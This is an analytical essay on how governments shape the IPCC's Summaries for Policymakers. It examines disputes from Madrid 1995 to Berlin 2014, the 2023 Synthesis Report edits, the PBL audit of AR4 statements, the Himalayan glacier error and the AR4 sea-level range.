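The 2023 SPM puts *k* at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, so another 100 billion tonnes adds about 0.045°C whenever people emit it. Each extra tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne, leaving more in the air, and these two effects happen to cancel out.

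This relationship has awkward consequences for governments. Warming stops only when carbon dioxide emissions fall to nearly zero. The world's fossil fuel reserves contain far more carbon than the budget for 1.5°C or 2°C allows, and staying within either budget would mean leaving much of those reserves in the ground. And if the total is fixed, countries have to divide what remains.

No government had asked for a carbon budget when the Panel planned AR5. The scientists who wrote the chapter on long-term climate change wanted to offer something new and relevant to policymakers, and some of them had helped to develop the concept. Several scientists behind it openly hoped to change how governments set targets. Others disagreed, including Ken Caldeira, whose own work had helped to establish the relationship behind the budget. He warned that calling some emissions "allowable" would encourage politicians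 to leave the problem to their successors. Accounts of delegates interfering with neutral science tend to leave out political aims like these, which came partly from the scientists themselves.

At the Working Group I plenary in September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the passage. One complaint was that a figure plotting temperature against cumulative carbon dioxide ignored other greenhouse gases. Review comments and rumours had led the authors to expect trouble. They had backed each sentence in the chapter with many references, and during the meeting they stayed in contact with colleagues elsewhere who could compile model data as soon as a delegate asked for it.

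The argument lasted into the early hours of the final day, and the passage was reportedly the last part of the SPM to pass. With the deadline and a press conference approaching, the objectors gave way in return for some additions.

The finding probably survived because several research teams had reached it independently and the authors could answer technical objections at once. Time pressure also helped, because here it worked against the objectors. In the 2022 mitigation session, authors felt the pressure more because they were desperate to finish. A deadline weakens whichever side is less willing to see the meeting fail, even if that side has the stronger evidence.

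A less reassuring case followed in 2014, when authors prepared a table of carbon budgets for the AR5 Synthesis Report and some developing countries asked for figures for 1.5°C. Most published studies had started from 2°C, so scientists had to construct the figures from models designed for higher limits. Lahn found that they included these weakly supported numbers for fear that the countries would otherwise oppose the table. The countries obtained more precision than the research could support, and did so in favour of a stricter target rather than to water the findings down.

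The table, which was in the longer report, passed without controversy, even though its last row compared the budgets with the carbon in fossil fuel reserves. This surprised scientists, who wondered whether Saudi Arabia had been paying attention.

### The Synthesis Report in March 2023

By 2023, governments had already approved much of the Synthesis Report's content in earlier SPMs. The report's authors had often copied sentences word for word from those summaries, so delegates argued mostly about which material to include. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin includes enough of the wording to follow several changes.

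| Subject | Text under discussion | Text after the change | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure | Would exceed the carbon budget for 1.5°C, with a reference to the budget for 2°C | Would do so "without additional abatement", with no reference to 2°C | Saudi Arabia, for the qualifier |
| Greenhouse gas emissions in 2010–2019 | Higher than in any previous decade | The same, but growing more slowly than in 2000–2009 | China |
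| Past carbon dioxide emissions | Focus on 1990–2019 | Shares for 1850–1989 (58%) and 1990–2019 (42%) | India and five others |
| Near-term mitigation | "Accelerated", "in the near term" | "Deep, rapid, and sustained", "this decade" | Germany, Tanzania and others |
| Cuts needed to limit warming | "Deep, rapid, and sustained" | "Strong" | Not recorded |

Abatement here means measures such as capturing the carbon dioxide from a power station. The qualifier is accurate, because a plant that captures its emissions adds less to the total. But the qualifier also makes it easier to argue that fossil fuel plants can keep running, and Germany thought it sounded prescriptive. Cutting the comparison with 2°C matters more, because that cut removed information. The authors replied that the comparison would need its own statement.

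The additions from China and India are also accurate. A reader learns more from both emission periods than from one. The slower growth rate is useful too, though it softens the sentence before it.

The same pattern produced a long footnote on carbon capture and storage. Germany, supported by Norway and two observer groups, wanted the SPM to mention the technology's limits, and the authors offered one sentence from the mitigation SPM. Saudi Arabia wanted the benefits mentioned too and proposed quoting the whole paragraph. France thought this could be a compromise, and the authors agreed.

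The best-known example of watering down from this session is the statement about cheaper solar and wind power. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Denmark asked to add it on the Saturday evening, after a contact group had discussed the paragraph. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed it, and the authors proposed adding the vaguer sentence about emission-intensive systems instead. India, supported by Brazil, objected even to that. By this account, press comparisons were wrong to treat the statement as draft text that Saudi Arabia had weakened.

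The approved paragraph therefore had more about costs than the text in front of delegates that evening. An earlier draft may have contained the stronger statement, but a record of the plenary can't show whether it did. The authors agreed to a similar request from Denmark on a later paragraph, and governments approved added wording on the large contribution of solar and wind to cutting emissions.

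Whether a request succeeded often depended on whether the material was already in the draft. India asked to delete a sentence stating that carbon dioxide levels were the highest in at least two million years. Nineteen countries objected, and the sentence stayed unchanged. France asked to add a figure showing the chain from emissions to warming. Fifteen countries supported the request, but Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and the figure was not added. Requiring consensus therefore favours what is already in the draft, which gives its authors a good deal of power, though a determined opponent can still force a deletion.

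A single delegation could change the text by persisting. Brazil wanted a paragraph on electric vehicles to mention biofuels as well. The chair offered to record Brazil's comment in the minutes and approve the text unchanged. Brazil refused, and the authors added a sentence on biofuels from the mitigation SPM.

### Motives and missing versions

These records show what delegates asked for, but it is harder to tell why. Germany, Luxembourg and China all questioned the deletion of the comparison with the 2°C budget. The two European countries may have wanted a stronger warning about fossil fuels. China had objected a year earlier to a text that singled out 1.5°C, and may have wanted 1.5°C and 2°C treated alike. The arguments the three countries made at the meeting would fit either motive.

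Even participants may not know why a country objects. In 2022, the mitigation authors brought the plenary a figure on climate investment that separated developed from developing countries. The US opposed the division, and China rejected a version without it, so the co-chair removed the figure. One interviewee told O'Reilly and colleagues that nobody, working online and through interpreters, could get the Chinese delegation to explain exactly what the problem was. An edited version appeared in the longer Synthesis Report a year later, with US opposition on the record.

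Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, use governments' written comments on a draft SPM to study how attempts to influence the text relate to national interests. If countries comment more on topics where they have more at stake, national interest is a plausible explanation. But those countries may also comment more because they know the subject best, and the pattern would not show why a particular delegate objected to a particular sentence.

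Observers of the plenary also cannot see what the authors left out of the SPM because they expected opposition. Before the 2022 mitigation session, the authors withdrew a figure on how feasible various ways of cutting emissions were. Governments had sent hostile comments, the research was relatively new to the IPCC, and the co-chairs did not feel strongly about keeping the figure. O'Reilly and colleagues could report the withdrawal only because they had followed the authors' work.

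Even the authors sometimes lose track of changes to the text. On the last day in Interlaken, China asked why a passage on finance now referred to developing "regions" instead of "countries". An author answered that they were as exhausted as the delegates and could not remember, and they restored "countries".

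## Disputed approvals in the words of those who took part

Authors and delegates can describe the contact groups and huddles that reporters leave out. Many who have done so were defending text they had written or a session they had run. People who were content with an approval had less reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make the process look more hostile than it usually is. These accounts are most useful where they can be checked against surviving drafts, letters or written comments. Such records exist for the disputes in Madrid in 1995 and Berlin in 2014, but there are fewer for Brussels in 2007.

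### Madrid, 1995: a "discernible human influence"

In November 1995, delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve Working Group I's Summary for Policymakers for the second assessment. The most important sentence, on whether people had already changed the climate, was approved with the wording that "the balance of evidence suggests" there is "a discernible human influence on global climate". Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, point out that caveats fill three-quarters of the paragraph, which begins by explaining that the human signal was still emerging from natural variability.

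The IPCC had no common definitions at the time for phrases such as "balance of evidence". Edwards and Schneider took it to mean that human activity was more likely than not a significant cause of the warming. The sentence was cautious by the estimate of Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who was in Madrid. He put the chance that natural variability had not caused the past century's warming at 80 to 90%, which would count as "likely" on the IPCC's later scale.

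The accusation that followed was mainly about chapter 8, which covered the evidence for the sentence. Its lead author was Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Santer revised the chapter in early December, after the delegates had gone home. The following May, the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, circulated a nine-page memo that called the revisions "scientific cleansing".

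Seitz (1996) made the charge in the *Wall Street Journal* in June, in *A Major Deception on Global Warming*. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had no part in the IPCC's work. He wrote that someone had changed or deleted more than 15 sections of the chapter after the scientists had accepted it, and that nearly all the changes removed hints of scepticism. He called this a "corruption of the peer-review process" and held Santer mainly responsible.

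Santer (1996) had already answered the memo in *Revisions to Chapter 8*, an email to the report's lead authors. The email and a press article Santer attached to it contain enough of both versions to compare their wording on the main points.

| Subject | Draft of October 1995 | Published chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | The results "point towards a human influence on climate" | The results "point towards a human influence on global climate" |
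| When scientists will be able to detect and attribute human-induced change | "We do not know" | The answer "must be subjective", and scientists disagree about whether they have already detected a change |
| Whether anyone has shown the cause | "No study to date has positively attributed all or part of that change" to people | "Few would be willing to argue that completely unambiguous attribution has already occurred" |

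Santer defended the second change on scientific grounds. The draft had combined the question of whether the climate was changing in an unusual way (detection) with the question of what was causing the change (attribution). Some scientists thought they had already detected an unusual change, but hardly anyone thought the cause was settled beyond doubt, so answering both questions with "we do not know" misrepresented scientific opinion. Santer had also removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one in addition to its executive summary. He had moved about half of its content to the section before.

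The third change is harder to defend as clarification. The draft stated that no study had positively linked climate change to people. The published sentence denies only that the link is completely unambiguous, which is a much weaker denial. Edwards and Schneider quote an editorial in *Nature* that found the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but conceded that the revisions may have caused "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's conclusions. The wording in the table supports both judgements.

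Seitz's claim about procedure was weaker than it sounded. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, includes the full replies from the IPCC's side. In one, IPCC chair Bert Bolin and the working group's two co-chairs explained that the plenary had accepted the chapters on condition that authors revise them in light of the discussion. Seitz had mistaken the October draft for the final version. The full Panel accepted the revised report in Rome later in December, and no member government ever supported the complaint. But the authors' claim that the rules required the changes was also too strong. Edwards and Schneider found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. Nobody reviewed the final version of the chapter.

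Bolin and the co-chairs also quoted a US government request that the authors "be prevailed upon to modify their text" after Madrid. They correctly offered it as proof that everyone expected revisions, but it also shows that a powerful government wanted the chapter changed, as critics suspected. The US government complained of "several inconsistencies", which could mean anything from poor editing to an unwelcome finding.

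Fred Singer, a critic of the IPCC, had spoken from the floor in Madrid. In a letter reproduced with Seitz's article, he cited IPCC officials who had told *Nature* that the revisions were meant to make the chapter conform to the SPM, and he asked whether a summary should conform to the report instead. In general it should, but the October draft had already concluded that the evidence pointed towards a human influence, so the SPM had a basis in the chapter before Santer revised it. The revisions removed blunt statements of doubt that fitted badly with that conclusion. About a fifth of the published chapter still dealt with uncertainties.

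The record therefore supports a charge of changed emphasis, but not of deception. Santer quotes the World Energy Council, another consortium of energy interests, which judged that the report had "retained scientific integrity". Its favourable judgement is more persuasive than one from 40 of Santer's colleagues. Santer told Physics Today (1996) that Seitz contacted none of the chapter's lead authors and no IPCC officials before publishing.

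Readers of the *Wall Street Journal* had little chance of working this out, because the newspaper printed Santer's reply without the names of the scientists who signed it and cut more than half of the letter from Bolin and the co-chairs, including its explanation of the review process. Under the current rules, the authors would have had to list their changes in writing.

### Two memories of the same argument

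Schneider's vivid recollections of Madrid show the limits of testimony from a well-informed witness. Several countries had objected to chapter 8, and a Kenyan delegate wanted to drop it entirely. The chair sent the objectors to a drafting group with about half a dozen authors. Saudi Arabia, which had led the opposition, sent nobody, then objected again when Santer presented the new text. Santer demanded to know why no Saudi delegate had come, and the head of the delegation replied that it was a small one. The Kenyan, his country's only delegate, then told the hall that he had managed to attend and now had no objection. In Schneider's account, this stopped the opposition from spreading.

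Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, gives a different account, based on a later news report. In that account, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al-Sabban told Santer that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world", not to have independent opinions, and Saudi Arabia gave way when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a long argument can include both exchanges. But Schneider's credits persuasion and Hughes's credits the threat of embarrassment, and which it was matters for the design of such meetings.

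Schneider admits to paraphrasing the Kenyan's speech from memory. He also recalls signing Santer's letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, but the reprint does not list him as a signatory. The slip is trivial, and he may have signed too late to be listed. Still, he was writing only about a year after the letter, which suggests some caution about dialogue that participants reconstruct decades later.

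### Brussels, 2007: confidence lowered overnight

Working Group II approved its AR4 summary in Brussels in April 2007, and this time the complaint was that governments had weakened the science. The session ran through the night and into an extra day. According to press reports that Hughes cites, a lead author walked out after objections from China and Saudi Arabia led to one statement being given a lower certainty. Hughes warns that accounts differ.

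Confidence grades still had numbers in 2007, so moving a finding from "very high confidence" (at least 9 in 10) to "high confidence" (about 8 in 10) roughly doubled the stated chance that it was wrong.

Hughes's account alone makes it plausible that the change in Brussels was a distortion, but doesn't prove it. The SPM understated the evidence if the chapter supported the higher grade, but the objectors improved the SPM if the authors had been overconfident. The walkout shows how strongly one author felt, not whether the higher grade was justified, and Hughes gives neither the disputed sentence nor the evidence behind it.

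The two governments had made such requests before. At Working Group I's session in Paris earlier that year, they proposed qualifying the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming, for instance by removing "very". The word stayed in the approved text. If authors could keep their wording on a more prominent finding in Paris, political pressure alone may not explain what happened in Brussels.

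Poor chairing is also part of the explanation. One person chaired the entire Brussels plenary, including a final stretch of more than 24 hours. A member of the working group's Bureau later told reviewers that this had not been very effective, and some participants called the plenary one of the worst meetings they had attended. The chair left the disputed passages until late in the week, when everyone was tired.

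De Pryck notes that the IPCC's leaders, by contrast, long presented approval as free of political interference. John Houghton, who had co-chaired the Madrid session, did so in a statement De Pryck cites from 2007, the year of the Brussels meeting. Like authors defending their text, chairs have an interest in defending their meetings.

### Berlin, 2014: the figures on income groups

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's AR5 summary on mitigation. They were already negotiating the agreement they hoped to reach in Paris the following year, and many of the delegates in Berlin were negotiators in those talks.

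The draft SPM sorted countries into four income groups, from high to low. Its figures showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries had risen sharply over the previous decade, while other evidence in the report showed emissions from industrialised countries levelling off. Associated Press, quoted by Common Dreams (2014), reported developing countries' objection that linking emissions to income growth would divert attention from developed countries, which had produced most past emissions. Hughes adds that opponents of the grouping expected negotiators to use the summary in talks on a new agreement.

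John Broome, an Oxford philosopher who was a lead author, gives the fullest account of the final night in *A philosopher at the IPCC*. He describes a coalition led by Saudi Arabia that insisted on deleting every figure that used income groups. Many countries objected, but the figures were deleted because keeping them required consensus.

The authors then asked to put references in the SPM to the same figures in the Technical Summary and the chapters. Saudi Arabia objected to this as well, and wanted to remove all references to any part of the report that mentioned income groups. Two governments suggested ways out:

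- The Netherlands proposed a footnote recording its objection to the deletion of the references, followed by a list of the missing figures.
- Brazil proposed adding a note to every chapter that used income groups, stating that they were not necessarily relevant to policymaking.

Neither proposal succeeded. The Dutch footnote would have kept the list of figures under the pretext of a protest, and the Brazilian note would have extended the dispute into chapters that governments are not supposed to edit. When the meeting ended at 7.30 on Saturday morning, Saudi Arabia had got its way on the references.

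Broome wrote that the figures contained no scientific errors and were "censored for political reasons only". He also wrote that the authors had approved everything in the SPM. He thought they might have saved the figures by jointly threatening to withdraw their names, but at 4.30 in the morning nobody was organised enough to do so. *At the IPCC*, his shorter version in the *London Review of Books*, describes the same events without using the word "censored".

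Rich countries as well as emerging economies had text removed. The Guardian, also quoted by Common Dreams, reported that rich countries' objections led to the removal of an entire section on the hundreds of billions of dollars a year they would have to pay to help developing countries grow without polluting. Someone who read only the authors' complaints would miss this, because most of them concern the figures.

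### Berlin, 2014: the section on international cooperation

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, and Zou Ji led the chapter on international climate agreements and were responsible for the matching section of the SPM. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins (2014) published the letter of complaint he had sent to the working group's co-chairs five days after the session.

According to the letter, delegates reached the section at about 10 pm on the final Friday and quickly refused to discuss it in plenary. The co-chairs set up a contact group at 11 pm and gave it two hours. To get any text through, the group removed anything that made any government uncomfortable. That took out almost 75% of the section, including nearly all the explanations and examples under its headings. The plenary approved the rest at about 3 am.

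The percentage is close to the two-thirds in Mach and colleagues' word count, which starts from an earlier draft. Stavins also reports that delegates in the contact group made it clear they were removing text that might weaken their position in the UN climate talks. Observers in the main hall can only guess at such motives. In a follow-up post, *Understanding the IPCC*, Stavins added that governments had not questioned the scientific validity of the removed text.

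Stavins's complaint is more credible because he did not blame anyone in particular. He praised the co-chairs, said that no single country or set of countries was responsible, and made clear that Zou Ji might disagree. He thought the problem was structural, because the IPCC had asked negotiators to approve an assessment of their own agreements, which gave them an "irreconcilable conflict of interest".

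The three co-chairs replied on 28 April, in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They confirmed that text had been removed because governments were unlikely to approve it. They defended the final version as scientifically credible because the authors had agreed to it, and said that the chapters and Technical Summary remained intact.

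Both sides agree on what happened despite having opposite reasons for writing, so the basic facts are about as well established as testimony can make them. They disagree about how much the authors' consent proves. It does show that the remaining sentences were accurate, which Stavins never disputed. But the authors had two hours around midnight to save the section, so they were poorly placed to insist that it also be informative.

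One phrase in the draft said that the Kyoto Protocol "does not directly regulate the emissions of non-Annex I countries" (broadly, developing countries) and that these emissions had grown rapidly. Hughes prints two written comments on it. She attributes both to developing countries, judging by their content because the IPCC had removed most of the names. One asked for the phrase to be deleted. The other asked the authors to make clear that emissions had grown rapidly for the group as a whole, since this was not true of every member. Both requests served the interests of developing countries, but only the first would have taken information away from readers.

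David Victor, another of the report's authors, said in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard 2014) that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the report had hinted at the fight over country data. Yet Hughes's selection of comments includes several arguments about how to divide countries and whether to stress past or recent emissions. Victor may still be right in a narrower sense, because the only comment there that mentions income groups asks which countries belong to each and does not object to their use. The authors could have expected an argument about categories, but perhaps not a demand to delete them all.

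### Whether dropping one way of grouping countries is distortion

Three articles by IPCC authors appeared in *Science* that July. Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended the deleted material. Pidcock (2014) reports in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* that the three argued the climate could not be stabilised unless both industrialised and emerging economies acted. They objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had spent years producing.

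Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought talk of government overreach was too simple. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's summary, *Political implications of data presentation*, they argued that shielding the SPM from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy, because approval gives governments a stake in the text. Hughes quotes them calling the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" in the negotiations.

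The third article was by Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, and Jan Minx, who headed the working group's support unit. They compared scientists to mapmakers, who chart the possible routes, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer rejected the suggestion that the SPM had become a summary *by* policymakers. He thought the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled.

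Emissions data are a good example of this entanglement, because each accurate way of presenting them makes different countries look responsible. Hughes prints governments' comments on the draft, which include a reasonable objection to each presentation.

| Presentation | What it emphasises | Objection in governments' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Growth since 2000 | Rapid increases in emerging economies | The result depends heavily on the first and last year |
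| Emissions per person | Higher emissions in developed countries | Several developing countries emit about as much per person as some developed ones |
| Total since 1850 | 52% from developed and 48% from developing countries, by one government's figures | Totals ignore differences in population |

No scientific rule requires an SPM to group countries by income. If governments had replaced the income groups with another accurate grouping, that would have been a choice of presentation rather than distortion. A useful test is whether the finding still holds when the grouping changes, and this one does. Victor and colleagues published one of the deleted charts in *Science*. It sorts countries by region, and Howard describes it as showing that much of the recent growth in emissions came from Asia.

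Governments removed the country data from the SPM instead of choosing another grouping, and then removed the references that would have led readers to it. A minister who read the summary could learn that global emissions were growing faster than before, but not which countries accounted for the increase. This omission was a distortion, because the underlying report supported a more accurate picture.

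China complained that the draft emphasised recent annual emissions and neglected historical totals and population. The complaint served China's interests, but it was a good argument for adding more figures. Showing growth, emissions per person and historical totals side by side would have answered it, and each camp would have had to accept something it disliked. The consensus rule made deletion easier, because any government that disliked one of the figures could block the whole set.

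### What Broome thought later

None of these accounts of Berlin comes from a delegate who wanted the figures removed. Most of the authors who wrote them had lost material they valued, but not all concluded that governments should be kept out. The economist Charles Kolstad told Howard that the SPM appeared to be a censored version of what the authors had written, but he thought it would be a mistake to move policymakers away from the process.

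Broome is an especially useful witness because he has described the same meeting twice, about a decade apart. The contact group for his section, on ethics, spent three and a half days on a single page, which grew to three pages. Developing countries wanted it to mention a right to development, and developed countries did not. One delegate warned the authors that his delegation was close to deleting the whole section. The authors replied that they would then no longer be SPM authors and would be free to go to the press, which seemed to calm the delegates. The section passed in a few minutes, to applause, at 1.20 on Friday morning.

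Soon after the meeting, Broome told a philosopher that the process was "hateful" and had made the text vaguer in many places. In *Philosophy protects the climate* (Broome, 2025), he still prefers precise sentences but sees "the benefit of this vagueness", because it gave governments less to disagree with. He also recalls that some of the vagueness came from fellow authors, who liked long sentences full of caveats and conditions.

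His example of what approval achieved is a sentence about distributional weights. These adjust a policy's costs and benefits to reflect that the same sum of money matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Without them, the lives of people who can pay less to reduce a risk appear less valuable. Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for leaving the weights out of its 2023 estimate of the harm from carbon emissions, and so valuing American lives 35 times as highly as Bangladeshi ones. He argues that the agency "failed to honour a national commitment", because the US had approved the sentence in Berlin.

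That overstates what approval means, because a government can accept a sentence as a fair summary of the research without promising to act on it. But the approval gives Broome's criticism more force, because the agency would have to explain why it departed from a sentence its own government had accepted.

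## Checks of the summaries against the chapters and against later events

People who attended the negotiations can say who asked for a change, but they often disagree about whether the result was accurate. Other evidence depends less on their accounts. Auditors can trace a summary's statements back to the chapters and the research behind them, and anyone can compare its projections with later events.

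### Tracing 32 statements to their sources

In January 2010 the press reported two errors in AR4's volume on impacts and adaptation, one about the melting of Himalayan glaciers and one about the share of the Netherlands that lies below sea level. After a debate in the Dutch parliament, the environment minister asked the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), which advises the Dutch government, to investigate.

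PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) starts from a table in the SPM of AR4's Synthesis Report with 32 entries on regional impacts, four for each of eight regions. PBL's analysts traced each entry through the longer Synthesis Report, Working Group II's SPM and Technical Summary, and the regional chapter to the research cited there. In some cases they also looked up that research's own sources. They classed factual mistakes as errors and recorded other weaknesses, such as generalising from too few cases, as comments. The IPCC's authors answered their questions, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work. PBL had ties to the IPCC, because its staff had written for IPCC reports and one of them had supplied the wrong figure for the Netherlands.

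The analysts found one minor error in the 32 statements, commented on seven others, and had no criticism of the remaining 24. The error was in an estimate that climate change would expose 75 to 250 million people in Africa to increased water stress by 2020. The IPCC had added the lowest figures for five parts of the continent to get the minimum, and the highest figures to get the maximum. But the figures in each total came from different runs of the climate model, so they should not have been added together. The corrected range was 90 to 220 million.

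PBL's most serious comments concerned a statement that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50%" by 2020. The chapter cited a report from a research institute, which cited official submissions by Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Only Morocco's contained the figure, and it applied to cereals in dry years, while the expected loss in normal years was 10%. Morocco's submission relied on a 2001 study that neither PBL nor the IPCC's authors could find. The IPCC's authors had added the statement after the last expert review, so no reviewer had seen it.

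PBL announced that the IPCC's findings were "overall considered well founded", and the IPCC said the audit confirmed its key conclusions (IISD, 2010). Pielke (2010), in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes*, found the audit "considerably more hard-hitting" than its press release. He had a point, because for seven of the 32 statements PBL could not fully trace how the authors had got from the evidence to the conclusion. The authors' explanations later made PBL more confident in these statements, but an official reading the report in 2007 did not have those explanations.

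The chapters contained more mistakes than the summaries. The table shows the most serious ones alongside the water stress estimate.

| Claim in AR4 | What was wrong | Highest document it reached |
|---|---|---|
| 75–250 million more people in Africa under water stress by 2020 | Should have been 90–220 million | SPM of the Synthesis Report |
| Productivity of South African fisheries could fall by 50–60% | The source gave this figure for extreme wind and turbulence | Chapter |
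| 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level | 26% does, and another 29% is prone to river flooding | Chapter |
| Himalayan glaciers could disappear, or shrink by four-fifths, by 2035 | No scientific source supported the date | Technical Summary (the shrinkage only) |

The error in the Dutch figure came from shortening a long report. PBL's director, Maarten Hajer, told the Press Herald that two figures had merged into one and nobody had noticed.

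### A selection that leaned towards harm

PBL also found that nearly all the impacts selected for the table were harmful. The chapter on Australia and New Zealand listed six key risks and four key benefits, but the table mentioned only one of the benefits. For Africa, the table included crops whose yields would probably fall but left out those whose yields would probably rise. Some statements gave only the top of a range, such as species losses of "up to 60%" in parts of Europe's mountains.

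Missing context had a similar effect. The study behind the African water estimate projected that, even without climate change, 1.5 to 2 billion more people worldwide would live in water-stressed river basins by 2025, mostly because of population growth. A reader who saw only the climate figure could not tell that population growth was the larger cause of the projected increase in water stress.

Martin Parry, who had co-chaired Working Group II, told PBL that the authors had chosen the impacts most relevant to policy. He argued that people usually take advantage of benefits without government help but often need help to protect themselves against harm. This is a reasonable way to select findings, and PBL compared it with normal practice in public health and counter-terrorism, but the summary did not explain the approach. PBL's own analysts at first thought the table was alarmist, until the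 authors explained how they had chosen its contents, and a minister could misread it the same way.

This was distortion through emphasis by the definition used here, although nearly every sentence was accurate. It began with the co-chairs' instructions to the authors, and governments then approved the result. PBL recommended that future summaries have separate sections on the full range of impacts, including benefits, and on the worst risks.

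### Where the glacier error was

The glacier claim was never in an approved SPM. The IPCC (2010) located it in one paragraph of the chapter on Asia, and the Technical Summary repeated part of that paragraph. The chapter described the likelihood of the glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. According to the next sentence, they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

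PBL traced the date to a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had taken it from a magazine story about an unpublished study, and that study gave no such date. The areas came from a rough 1996 estimate for all glaciers outside the polar regions, and the year in that estimate was 2350. Himalayan glaciers cover only about 30,000 square kilometres, as the same section of the chapter correctly stated. To vanish by 2035, they would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999.

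The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reconstructs how the claim got through two rounds of review. Six experts commented on the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. In the second round, one reviewer noticed the contradiction and wrote "100,000? You just said it will disappear." Another pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing. The chapter's authors changed nothing, and the Review Editors, whose job was to make sure they considered such comments, did not insist.

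The Indian government objected to a related passage in the draft SPM, calling its conclusion "very drastic" and asking the authors to add a reference or delete it. The passage was removed before delegates began the line-by-line approval, and the approved SPM had only a more general sentence about floods, rock avalanches and water supplies. India's objection may have been the reason, but the authors mentioned in their reply that they were also removing boxes and cutting the text for every region to eight to ten lines. Nobody raised the same objection to the chapter.

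PBL thinks that errors rarely reach an SPM because governments go through it word by word. The glacier case supports a weaker claim, that when many governments read a short text closely, someone has a good chance of noticing an implausible statement. But the statement on African yields got through two approval plenaries, one for Working Group II and one for the Synthesis Report. If a delegate had asked for a reference, the authors could have supplied one, but finding the problem meant following that reference through several documents, which nobody can do in a meeting. PBL therefore suggested that governments check the sources of draft statements during the written review, and share the work among themselves.

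The glacier claim was kept out of the SPM but still reached the news. Rosenthal (2010), in *U.N. Panel's Glacier Warning Is Criticized as Exaggerated*, described the 2035 date as "much quoted". Fewer people have checked the Technical Summary than the SPM, which matters to readers who prefer it because governments have not bargained over it.

### High confidence in vague statements

The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair had asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures after the errors came to light. A committee of 12 experts held meetings and interviews and circulated a questionnaire, and more than 400 people contributed. Unlike PBL, the committee did not trace a fixed set of statements, so it could identify weaknesses in the procedures but could not measure how often they led to errors.

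The committee's main criticism on uncertainty was that Working Group II had attached high confidence to statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to be wrong. Many of the 71 conclusions in the SPM's section on future impacts gave neither a date nor the amount of warming they assumed. One, with "very high confidence", was that nearly all European regions would be negatively affected by "some future impacts of climate change", a claim that could hardly turn out to be false.

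The committee noted that "up to" had the same effect in the statement on African yields, which was rated "high confidence". For statements like these, it wanted authors to describe the amount of evidence and level of agreement instead of giving a probability. The IPCC changed its confidence scale that year, but a confidence grade without a number can still make a vague statement look like a finding.

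Respondents raised more concerns about line-by-line approval than about any other part of the process. Many suspected political motives, though most agreed that governments needed a stake in the text. The committee pointed out that all-night sessions favour large delegations and people with stamina. It also saw a difficulty for authors who sit beside their own government's delegates, especially if that government employs them. It recommended that governments submit written comments before the plenary, and suggested that they could approve the SPM section by section.

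The committee also thought governments' different agendas "might cancel each other out". That could happen if governments voted, or if each could only add text. When they must reach consensus, different agendas often lead to text being deleted, as happened in Berlin four years later.

### The sea-level range in AR4

Working Group I's AR4 summary projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099. The lower figure came from the scenario with the least warming and the higher one from the scenario with the most. According to the heading above them, the figures excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

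Ice sheets lose ice when their surface melts and when their glaciers flow into the sea. The flow can speed up, for example when warm water thins the floating ice that holds a glacier back. The AR4 projections assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. They left out any further acceleration because, in the SPM's words, "a basis in published literature is lacking". The SPM added that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 cm higher if the flow increased in proportion to warming, that larger values were possible, and that it could not give an upper limit.

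The 59 cm was therefore not a worst case, but many news reports and commentators quoted "18 to 59 cm" without the exclusion, which was in the table's heading and easily lost when the numbers were copied. Some compared the range with the 9 to 88 cm in the 2001 report and concluded that the IPCC had become less worried, although the two ranges did not cover the same things.

Governments with their own experts could avoid this mistake. PBL reported that the Dutch meteorological institute expected sea level along the Dutch coast to rise 35 to 85 cm by 2100, and that worst-case estimates for the Netherlands were 130 to 150 cm. Countries without such institutes had to rely more on the IPCC's table.

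Later reports raised the projections, partly because scientists had learned to model more of the ice flow.

| Report | Rise across all scenarios | Periods compared | Treatment of ice flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR4 (2007) | 18–59 cm | 1980–1999 and 2090–2099 | Excludes future acceleration |
| AR5 (2013) | 26–82 cm | 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 | Includes acceleration, but not a collapse of Antarctic ice that rests below sea level |
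| AR6 (2021) | 28–101 cm | 1995–2014 and 2100 | Includes the better-understood processes, and warns separately that a rise approaching 2 m cannot be ruled out |

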